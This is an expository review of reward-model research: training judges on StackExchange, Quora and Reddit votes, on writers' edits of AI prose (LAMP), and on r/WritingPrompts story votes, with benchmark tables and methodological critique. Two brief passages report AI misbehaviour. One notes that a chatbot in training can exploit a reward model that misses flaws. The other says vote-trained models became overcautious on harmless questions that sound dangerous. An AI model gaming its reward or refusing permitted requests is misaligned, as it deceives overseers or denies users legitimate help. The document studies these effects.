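In one training pair from the mathematics board, someone asked whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The chosen answer, with 16 upvotes, begins "Not in general" and gives as a counterexample a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at √2. This function is continuous on the rationals because √2 is irrational. The rejected answer, with 6 upvotes, begins "Yes, it's possible" and then states the condition under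 which such an extension exists. Both answers contain correct mathematics, but voters preferred the one that answered the question as asked.

To compare forums, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 800,000 pairs from each and ran it on five sets of tests. Two sets come from PPE, which Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. PPE contains 16,038 preferences from Chatbot Arena visitors and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled answers that a program can check for correctness. RMB consists mainly of GPT-4's preferences, with checks by people. RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include answers with deliberate flaws. Wang and colleagues left out RM-Bench's restyled answers, so their RM-Bench scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.

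| Training data | RewardBench | RMB | Arena votes | RM-Bench | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all boards | 84.4 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| Programming board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 74.9 | 63.0 |
| All boards except those two | 85.7 | 76.2 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 59.4 |
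| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Quora, filtered by a reward model | 85.4 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM, an open general reward model | 89.8 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 75.4 | 64.3 |

Training on StackExchange votes gave the best results of any forum on all five tests, and on two of them it beat ArmoRM, which was trained on general preference data. Neither Quora nor Reddit was clearly better than the other. Reddit scored 8 points higher than Quora on RewardBench but only 5 points above chance on the Arena votes.

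Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each of the three forums and one on HelpSteer2, a small set of answers rated by trained annotators. They tested each model on preference pairs from the other sources. Of the three forum models, the StackExchange model transferred best. Accuracies can be compared only within the same test source, because some sources are much harder to predict than others.

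The difference between Quora and StackExchange seems to lie more in the votes than in the texts. Wang and colleagues scored the Quora pairs with Qwen's 72-billion-parameter reward model and discarded those where its ranking differed from the votes. A model trained on the remaining pairs did about as well as the StackExchange model. The same filter changed little on StackExchange, where the largest gain was 2 points, on the checkable answers. The researchers attribute this to the site's strict moderation, which removes replies without much content. However, the filter keeps only labels that match the rankings of a much larger reward model, so the filtered Quora model partly learns that model's preferences.

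They conclude instead that developers shouldn't treat forum votes as noisy. Their main evidence is a model trained only on the discarded StackExchange pairs where the reward model had disagreed most strongly with the voters. It scored 15.8% on RewardBench, so reversing all its verdicts would give 84.2%, as good as a model trained on the pairs the filter kept. They infer that the discarded votes are as consistent as the others but express the opposite preference. However, much of this result follows from how the filter works. The labels it discards all contradict the large reward model, so any model trained on them will learn the reverse of that model's preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence about why people voted as they did. For a developer who wants a general judge, those labels are wrong. The filtered and unfiltered StackExchange models score nearly the same, which fits the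 earlier arithmetic showing that a large dataset can outweigh random errors.

Requiring a minimum gap between the two answers in a pair helped when language models graded the answers, but made little difference when the scores were votes. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with a gap of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. Averaged over the five tests, the models scored 70.3%, 71.3%, 71.3% and 70.7%. The smallest gaps gave the worst result on RewardBench, 79.9% against 84–86% for the others, but the best on RM-Bench. The size of the gap probably matters little because votes depend on how many people see an answer as well as how good it is. A gap of 15 on a question that thousands of people read may mean no more than a gap of 2 on an obscure one, so a fixed threshold selects popular questions as much as clear differences in quality.

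### The model trained only on mathematics

The model trained only on questions and answers from the mathematics board came within 2 points of the full StackExchange model on RMB and RewardBench and matched it on the Arena votes. The Arena scores were 62.9% and 62.8%, a difference within the sampling error of about 0.4 points for some 16,000 pairs. The programming board gave much the same results, as did a version of the programming data in which the researchers sampled rare topics more often to increase variety.

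Some of this isn't transfer, because the tests include mathematics. RM-Bench has sections on mathematics and code, which may be why the mathematics and programming boards each beat the full StackExchange mixture there by about 2.5 points. But the prompts in Chatbot Arena and RMB cover the full range of what people ask chatbots, and a model that had learned only to check algebra would do badly on them.

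Changing the topic within StackExchange moved the RewardBench score by no more than 2.4 points, while changing the forum moved it by 15. These figures support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". Quora and Reddit also cover many subjects, so variety of topic didn't make up for less informative votes. In the terms used earlier, a new StackExchange board is mostly a covariate shift, because the texts change but the voters want the same things, while a new forum also brings new criteria. The genre hardly changed. StackExchange answers and chatbot answers are both explanatory prose that responds to a question, and both should be correct, complete and to the point, so these results don't imply that the mathematics model could judge a short story.

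It is also unclear how much the model learned from the votes. If Qwen2.5 could already tell good answers from poor ones, any reasonably consistent set of labels might be enough to connect that knowledge to a score, and votes from the mathematics board would work as well as those from any other. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a baseline in which Qwen2.5 is prompted to judge answers without training on the votes.

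*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar result in the opposite direction, from chat to mathematics, though for language models trained by reinforcement learning rather than for reward models. One language model was trained on a reward model's scores for 5,000 chat prompts, only 4.4% of them about mathematics or statistics. It reached 79.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, against 79.8% for a model rewarded for correct answers to mathematics questions. Chat scores are unlikely to teach much mathematics, so both kinds of training probably drew out an ability the model already had. Training on votes from the mathematics board may likewise draw out an existing ability to judge general preferences.

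### Scaling to 15 million votes

Wang and colleagues then built about 15 million pairs from all the usable StackExchange posts they could collect, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, which they sorted into three kinds.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
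| Deliberately flawed answers (3 sets) | Improves steadily | Improves steadily | Improves steadily |
| Checkable answers (6 sets) | No improvement | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Improves on all |
| Subjective preference (3 sets) | Flat or worse | Flat or worse | Flat or worse |

The flawed answers either contain planted factual errors or are well written but incomplete or off topic. Loss on these answers followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion each time the amount of data doubled. Accuracy eventually reached about 90% on two of the three sets. Forum readers penalize such flaws, and a chatbot in training can exploit a reward model that misses them.

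The checkable questions test programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. A reward model needs some knowledge of physics to judge a hard physics answer. Training on StackExchange votes may make a model prefer correct answers, but a small model often can't identify them, which would explain why only the largest improved throughout.

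The safety results were less consistent. The models became good at recognising harmful requests, but late in training they got worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about weapons in a video game. Training on more votes apparently made them too cautious.

After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped, and its gradients, which determine the size of each update, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and take it to mean that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They don't show a matching jump on the test sets, so their interpretation remains a guess.

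Training on data other than votes can also give power laws. *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) pretrains reward models to tell apart the outputs of different language models, which requires no preference labels, and finds that the loss on held-out data falls as a power law with model size and with computation. But that loss measures how well the model does its own pretraining task. Wang and colleagues measured loss on tests made by other people, which is a harder condition and the one that matters for transfer.

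### Why agreement with people's preferences stopped improving

The three subjective test sets are the Arena votes, HelpSteer2's expert ratings and GPT-4's preferences from RMB. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on them mainly to style. People and language models often favour longer answers with more formatting. Reward models trained on votes begin with the same bias, then lose some of it as they are trained on more data. If the test labels keep the bias, a model that loses it will seem to get worse.

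There is good evidence that a model trained on StackExchange votes starts by favoring longer answers and gradually learns the exceptions. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer was the longer one, but on only 57% of those in which it was the shorter. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose. Forum data contains many exceptions because length predicts votes only weakly. Preference data from two fixed language models contains fewer, and a larger dataset of that kind doesn't weaken the model's reliance on length.

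The second half is less well supported. To remove the effect of style, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts each test label from the difference between the reward model's two scores and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Arena votes and HelpSteer2. More training pairs still didn't help, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as an open question. The correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, yet the loss there hadn't fallen either. Style therefore hid some of the benefit of a larger model, but it doesn't explain why millions more votes didn't help.

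Noisy test labels are another possible cause. Arena visitors often disagree, and some are plainly wrong. One visitor preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The rejected answer gave a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13), and the forum-trained model preferred it. Errors like this limit the accuracy a model can reach, but the models hadn't reached that limit. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the Arena votes. The same model trained instead on RLHFlow, a general preference collection of about the same size, agreed with 65.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter model with 67.6%.

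Noise in the labels can also raise the loss without lowering accuracy, because a wrong label adds more to the loss when the model is confident. This could explain the losses that rose during training, but it can't explain the failure to improve, because the corrected losses didn't fall with more data either. The formula for style also rescales the model's scores, which corrects overconfidence.

The explanation that fits best is that forum voters and chatbot users judge answers by partly different criteria. Both want answers to be correct and relevant, and a model learns that much quickly. Further votes teach it the finer preferences of StackExchange voters, which differ from those of the people who label the tests. The gap of nearly 3 points between models trained on StackExchange and RLHFlow, with the same base model and similar amounts of data, is consistent with this.

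Best-of-N selection supports the same conclusion. The researchers had their models choose among 256 answers to each prompt in two chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is instructed only to pick the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. The answers this model selected became shorter as training went on, which helped on Arena Hard but not on AlpacaEval.

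Qwen gives a broader version of this explanation in its notes on the released *WorldPM-72B* model. A subjective verdict averages many qualities, and as training continues the model moves closer to the judges on some and further from them on others, so overall agreement stays flat. This may well be right, but it would fit almost any flat result unless someone measures each quality separately, and Wang and colleagues controlled only for length and formatting.

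Using a model of votes in place of human judgement creates a related problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large judge on votes for short stories, then freezes it as a reference that can assess any new text. The paper notes that this judge learned an ordering implied by votes, not judgements that people made on request. If votes and readers' considered judgements differ, a smaller model can match the reference more and more closely without getting better at judging stories.

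### Fine-tuning after training on votes

Training on votes may still be a useful first step even when votes are a poor final standard, which was the original idea in 2021. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on three general preference datasets, with and without first training them on the StackExchange pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback about 100,000 and RLHFlow about 800,000. Wang and colleagues count all three as human preference data, although GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracies, corrected for style, without and then with prior training on votes.

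| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Planted factual errors | 81.0 → 82.2 | 80.2 → 79.5 | 85.7 → 84.5 |
| Incomplete or off-topic answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
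| Average gain over all 18 accuracy tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows, as Askell and colleagues found with much less data. With 800,000 general pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on average from 15 million votes, while the 7-billion-parameter model still gained 2.6, 1.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets. The paper's figures look larger because they are relative. For example, it reports the rise from 60.8% to 69.3% on code as a 14% gain.

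Most of the improvement came on tests with checkable answers. Agreement with the Arena votes also rose in every case, but by less, with gains of 0.8 to 1.9 points for the larger model. Training on more forum votes alone had not improved that model's agreement with Arena visitors. This suggests that the model had already learned features that matter to chatbot users but needed those users' labels to weigh them properly. Fine-tuning also lowered the vote-trained model's accuracy on planted factual errors from about 90% to between 80% and 85%.

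Wang and colleagues took reward models with and without prior training on votes, fine-tuned them on Alibaba's internal preference data, and used them to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. On Alibaba's own tests, which follow Arena Hard's method, prior training on votes raised the chatbot's score from 56.6 to 64.5 in programming and from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 in answering open questions. The gain in creative writing is surprising because the reward model was first trained on technical answers, though the internal preference data may also have contained creative writing. Qwen recommends fine-tuning the released model for each task before using it.

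## Expert edits of AI prose as training for judging writing quality

Forum votes are plentiful, but they don't show what was wrong with the losing answer. A professional writer who edits a text marks each fault and replaces it, so a small number of edits might teach a model a lot. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 edited paragraphs, whereas the largest models based on forum votes were trained on about 15 million pairs. They tested their models on five sets of writing and concluded that the models generalise strongly.

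### How writers made the edits

The training data comes from LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a dataset that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). They collected paragraphs from well-regarded publications. About three quarters were fiction from the *New Yorker*, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into an open-ended prompt, such as a request to describe a city at sunset. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each responded to a third of the prompts, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

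The researchers recruited eighteen writers through Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to edit the answers. The writers could change any phrase but had to assign each change to one of seven faults: cliché, needless exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of detail, awkward wording or inconsistent tense. They made seven or eight changes per paragraph on average. They earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, so each pair of original and edited paragraphs cost about $4. The 2024 collection had 1,057 paragraphs, and the version used for the reward models has 1,282.

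After editing, the writer graded the original and edited paragraphs on a scale from 1 to 10. In one example, a narrator waits in a car for a call during heavy rain. The draft compares the sound of the rain to a heartbeat, and the writer cut the comparison. The normalised grade rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

The writers graded their own work, so these labels may exaggerate how much the edits improved the text. But a paid professional has little reason to make a paragraph worse, so the edited version is probably better in nearly every pair. The pairs are also unusually clean, because the two texts tell the same story in mostly the same words and differ only where a writer saw a fault.

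Every chosen text contains phrases written by a person, while the rejected texts are entirely machine-written. By the formula of Curci and colleagues, a feature that all the chosen texts have and none of the rejected ones have predicts 100% of the labels. A model could therefore take a shortcut and learn to recognise machine prose instead of weak prose. The two overlap because the faults that writers removed are typical of language models.

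### Pairs, grades and two types of model

Each edited paragraph gives four training examples. Two pair the draft with the edited version, once in each order, and the model must answer 1 or 2. The other two are single paragraphs with their grades. The 1,000 training paragraphs yield 2,000 pairs and 2,000 graded paragraphs. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained models on the pairs alone, on the graded paragraphs alone, and on both.

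For each graded example, the model predicts a score between 1 and 10, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the writer's grade instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, a 7 can therefore be interpreted on its own, as roughly "a paragraph that these writers would grade 7".

The first type of model is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder (a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it). It averages its internal representations of the words in a paragraph into one vector. A linear layer turns this vector into a numerical grade. To compare two paragraphs, the model processes them together and chooses between them using the cosine similarity of their vectors.

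The second type is Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to write its verdict or grade as text. Some versions were also trained on rationales, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the whole training set by imitating five examples from two professional writers. In one rationale, the preferred text says plainly that a mother "slowly emerged from her all-consuming grief", while the rejected draft compares her recovery to a flower after winter.

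Including a rationale in the input with each training pair raised Llama's average over the five test sets from 57.6% to 70.2%. This gain is a little puzzling, because a rationale that praises paragraph 2 reveals the answer, and the model had no rationales at test time. Llama averaged 67.3% when trained to write the rationales itself.

### The five test sets

The Writing Quality Benchmark has five test sets. It contains 4,729 judgements because four of the sets include every pair in both orders.

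| Test set | Different pairs | Texts | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP-test | 603 | AI draft, AI-edited version, writer-edited version | Rankings by three professional writers |
| Art or Artifice | 72 | A *New Yorker* story and three AI stories from the same prompt | Rankings by three experts |
| Style Mimic | 150 | A paragraph by a prize-winning author and an MFA student's imitation | The original counts as better |
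| Synthetic Mirror | 560 | A paragraph by a prize-winning author and an AI version of it | The original counts as better |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two chatbot answers to a creative-writing request | Votes by visitors to the public site |

The paper lists the first four sets as expert-judged, but for Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror, nobody compared the two texts. The original is labeled as better because of its author's standing. This is a weak label, like one based on the assumption that a larger model writes better answers.

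LAMP-test has the same kind of drafts, edits and judges as the training data, so it does not test transfer. The other four tests do, but three of them are close to the training data. The human texts in Art or Artifice and Synthetic Mirror come from the *New Yorker*, the source of most LAMP prompts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the machine texts in Synthetic Mirror and two thirds of the drafts that the LAMP writers corrected in 2024. Only LM Arena differs from the training data in both the kind of request and the kind of judge.

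### Results

The table gives accuracies in per cent. Pangram is a commercial AI detector. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it as a judge by preferring whichever text it rated as less machine-written. Skywork is a general reward model. The last column leaves out Synthetic Mirror.

| Model | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Mean | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
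| ModernBERT, pairs and grades | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 | 67.9 |
| ModernBERT, grades only | 100.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 73.4 | 66.8 |
| ModernBERT, pairs only | 99.5 | 54.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 46.8 | 67.7 | 59.8 |
| Llama, pairs with rationales | 100.0 | 80.5 | 74.9 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
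| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 |

The best trained model leads o3, the best general model in the comparison, by 10 points on average. That lead comes entirely from two test sets, LAMP-test and Synthetic Mirror. On the other three, o3 scored higher without any training on edits. Two of these differences are within sampling error, but the gap of almost 9 points on LM Arena is not. Training on edits clearly taught the model to judge edits and to prefer prize-winning authors to GPT-4o, but there is no evidence in these scores that it made the model a better judge of other writing than a strong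 general model.

The general models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 40.9% and o3, released a year later, averaged 64.3%, so a current model would probably score higher.

GPT-4o picked the original author's paragraph in only 7.5% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, so reversing its verdicts would give 92.5%. It could evidently tell the two kinds of text apart but preferred the machine's. In one case, a language model rated an AI version of a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux above the original and praised the AI version's emotional depth. A model with this bias can do well on Synthetic Mirror mainly by reversing its preference, while learning little else. Five examples in the prompt were enough to raise GPT-4o's score to 39.5%.

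### AI authorship as a shortcut

Pangram's results show how much of the benchmark requires only telling AI text from human text. The detector doesn't assess writing quality, yet it scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and averaged 65.0% overall, above every general model. It scored at chance on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, and on LM Arena, where AI wrote both.

Art or Artifice mixes the two situations. Each prompt has one human story and three machine stories, so three of the six pairs include the human story. The paper gives this share as a quarter, but its own description implies half. If the experts nearly always preferred the human story, a judge that always picked it and guessed on the other pairs would score about 75%. Pangram scored 72.6%. The best reward model was right on 58 of the 72 pairs. If it got all 36 pairs with a human story right, it got 22 of the 36 pairs of machine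 stories right, or 61%. Guessing would get at least 22 right about one time in eight.

Style Mimic is therefore the best evidence that the model learned more than AI detection. Signs of machine authorship can't help there, and 67.3% on 150 pairs is well above chance. One possible explanation is that students working from a detailed description of a passage spell out what the original only implies, and needless exposition is one of the faults the LAMP writers removed. But the result depends heavily on the model. ModernBERT trained only on grades reached 59.3%, and five of the seven Llama versions scored between 35.6% and 43.0%, so they more often preferred the imitations. Training on edits doesn't reliably produce this ability, and o1 and o3 showed it without such training.

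Later experiments by members of the same group show why it is risky for a judge to rely on AI authorship. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and language models imitated 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. Some of the machine excerpts came from prompting with examples, and others came from a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on one author's complete works.

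Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The preferences of readers with MFA training also changed sharply. In a contest of the same design, reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert judges preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of comparisons after fine-tuning. A judge model that marked down every AI text would usually have agreed with the experts on the prompted excerpts and disagreed with them on most of the fine-tuned ones.

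The same experiments also support a more favourable reading of the reward model. Among excerpts from prompted models, trained readers were much less likely to choose those with a high AI-detector score, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Among excerpts from fine-tuned models, the penalty largely disappeared, as did the part due to clichés. Clichés are both a sign of AI authorship and a fault that expert readers dislike, so a reward model that learns to penalise them has learned something true about quality and also becomes a passable AI detector. However, it has little left to judge by when machine prose no longer has these faults.

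### Chance on the public's preferences

The best reward model correctly predicted 51.0% of votes on 1,959 LM Arena pairs, which is within the 48% to 52% range that guessing would usually give. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd judgements are broader and noisier than those of experts.

Noise is only part of the explanation. Other models predict the same votes better, so the votes contain a pattern that the edit-trained model missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these 1,959 pairs as one of seven tests. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 59.6% without training as a judge, and six public reward models scored between 52.8% and 59.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts raised Gemma to 61.9%, and the paper's own method raised it to 65.2%.

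Their method used 60,000 preference pairs from many domains. People had written critiques for 12,000 of them, and 6,000 others came from LitBench, a collection of Reddit votes on short stories. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points a good comparison of two answers should mention. The judge earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and up to 0.5 more for covering those points. Removing only this extra reward lowered the score to 62.1%. People's written reasons therefore helped on this set too, but they were one part of a broad mixture that also included other readers' preferences.

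Differences in taste probably explain much of the failure. In the comparison by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, trained readers strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI, while college-educated general readers judged the AI excerpts to be better written. The general readers also agreed very little with each other, with agreement beyond chance of 0.08, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. In the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters and specific literary devices.

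This is the label shift described earlier. A general reader may find a paragraph easy to follow that a trained writer would cut for stating the obvious. The 51.0% result on LM Arena matters a great deal to someone building a general writing assistant, but it may not matter at all to a publisher who wants the judgement of professional editors.

### Nine writers rank the model's choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model to filter revisions of AI drafts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts from 90 instructions for fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the LAMP edits, then revised the drafts in three steps: listing the weak phrases, proposing a replacement for each and inserting the replacements. The researchers generated 20 revisions of each draft, scored them with the reward model and discarded any that scored below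 the draft.

Nine professional writers then ranked three texts for each draft: the draft itself, a random revision and the revision the reward model scored highest. Three writers ranked each set. The average rank (1 is best) was 1.58 for the highest-scoring revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The same fine-tuned models wrote both revisions, so the gap of about half a rank between them measures the reward model's contribution. The random revision ranked only slightly above the draft, so most of the benefit came from selection rather than editing.

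The writers agreed with the model's ordering in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Agreement was higher with the majority of the three writers than with individual writers. Agreement should rise with the score difference if a score is well calibrated, as it does here. In practice, users can treat differences below half a point as ties.

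The highest-scoring revision ranked first on average in all three domains, including marketing, which LAMP doesn't cover, so the training transferred to a new topic and purpose. The preference for this revision was stronger for fiction than for non-fiction, and for GPT-4o's drafts than for Llama's. The researchers attribute the second difference to a lack of Llama drafts in the training data. This conflicts with their 2024 description of LAMP, in which Llama wrote a third of the drafts.

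In other respects the study stayed close to the training data. The texts were again machine drafts and edited versions of them, the fine-tuned models had learned to edit from LAMP, and the judges again came from MFA programmes. The study also didn't have the writers rank revisions selected by an AI detector or a prompted general model, which would have shown how much of the benefit depends on this particular reward model.

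In a smaller test, the researchers applied the original expert edits to a draft one at a time and scored each intermediate version. The median score rose by about 0.2 with every edit, although the model had been trained only on texts with all the edits or none. The model evidently responds to small changes. But each edit both removes a fault and replaces some machine phrasing with a person's, so either change could explain the rising score.

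### Grades from an author's standing

A reward model trained only on AI-written paragraphs and their corrected versions has no examples of excellent writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore retrained theirs with 180 more paragraphs, which they scored by group instead of grading individually. They gave a 10 to all 100 paragraphs from five prize-winning authors (20 each). The other 80 came from MFA students who had published in literary magazines such as the *Paris Review*, and all received 7.5, the midpoint between 5 (average) and 10 (best).

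The researchers then scored new texts based on 50 passages from the Style Mimic data. With a short prompt of about 30 words, the language models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while the prize-winning authors' original passages had a median of 8.9. With prompts of 150 to 200 words that described the content in detail, the best models of early 2025 (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached about 7.0. MFA students who wrote from the same descriptions had a median of 8.6. The researchers take the high scores for the 50 original passages as evidence of generalisation, and conclude that language models were still far behind trained writers.

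The five authors whose training paragraphs received a 10, the highest possible grade, also appear in the Style Mimic data used to test the model. The effect of this overlap depends on how many of the 50 test passages are theirs. If each passage is by a different author, as the later experiment with 50 authors suggests, only five passages are affected and the median would barely change. Leaving those five authors out of the test would have shown whether the overlap affected the result.

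A more serious problem is that the new grades coincide with who wrote the text. In the retraining data, every text that a person wrote from scratch had a grade of 7.5 or 10, so there was no mediocre human writing. The rest were machine drafts or corrected versions of them. A model that had learned only to tell human from machine prose would also score authors and students high and language models low, so this ranking doesn't show that the model recognises good writing.

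The scores for the two human groups also suggest that the model learned the difference between human and machine text much better than the difference between a prize-winner and a student. In training, prize-winning authors scored 2.5 points higher than published students. In the test, the medians differed by only 0.3, and the students' imitations scored well above the 7.5 that their peers' published work had received. The students' imitations may instead have been nearly as good as the originals, but nobody asked readers to compare them.

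The scoring model gave machine text higher scores when the prompts contained more detail. That could reflect better writing, but the writing models may also have reused some details from the original authors' work. The descriptions they were given came from that work and were between half and three quarters as long as the passages they had to write.

Independent readings support part of the ranking. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers examine individual expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and in machine versions of it. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors, although each model supplied only five passages. The reversal after fine-tuning on an author's books shows that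 this gap isn't a fixed property of machine writing, so grades based on who wrote a text go out of date when models improve.

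## Reddit votes on short stories, and tests on stories of matched quality

If people wrote both texts in every training pair, a model can't do well by recognising machine prose. Reddit's r/WritingPrompts board is a source of such pairs. One user posts a premise, others respond with short stories, and readers vote on them. The board holds more than a million stories, and *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned some of them into 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Each pair has two stories for the same premise, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards.

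### How LitBench filters votes

Stories posted earlier have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes and a length between 50 words and 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). The lower vote count also had to be at least 25% below the higher one, so a story with 10 upvotes could be paired with one that had 14, but not with one that had 13.

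The longer story won in 65% of the pairs that passed these filters. The researchers balanced length by deleting pairs, treating small and large length differences separately.

In one pair, the prompt asks for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winner, a singer opens the velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause and then starts to shampoo her hair. In the loser, Satan defeats God, and the last words reveal that the scene is a room in an asylum. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprise or a joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. They also trained a simple model on 32 automatically extracted features of the pairs, and it predicted 61.2% of held-out labels correctly. Characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long passages of world-building counted against it.

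To test the filters, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two larger sets. The first had 395,000 pairs and kept the vote minimum and the vote gap, but not the timing rule or the length balancing. The model trained on it scored about 65% on the LitBench test. The second had 1.03 million pairs and kept the timing rule and the vote gap, but not the length balancing. The model trained on it scored about 70% and nearly always preferred the longer story. Training on the filtered set gave better results than either, with a small fraction of the pairs.

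Random errors alone are unlikely to explain this. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a set nine times as large would be less useful only if more than a third of its labels were wrong. Accuracy on the larger sets also stopped rising as the researchers added pairs, which suggests that the models learned a shortcut. Without the timing rule, winners are probably often early stories, and a model may learn to favor signs of hurried writing. This would lower its test score, because the winner in the test is always the later story. Part of the filters' advantage therefore comes from testing on pairs that passed the same filters as the training pairs. The filters are still sensible for a developer who wants to measure quality, since posting early or writing at length doesn't in itself make a story better.

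### Trained models and untrained judges

The best ordinary reward model, based on Llama with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. A generative reward model based on Qwen, which answered with a single letter, did about as well. The best untrained judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 73%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and GPT-4.1 70%. The researchers tried several prompts, some of which asked the judge to predict Reddit votes, and used the most accurate one for each model family.

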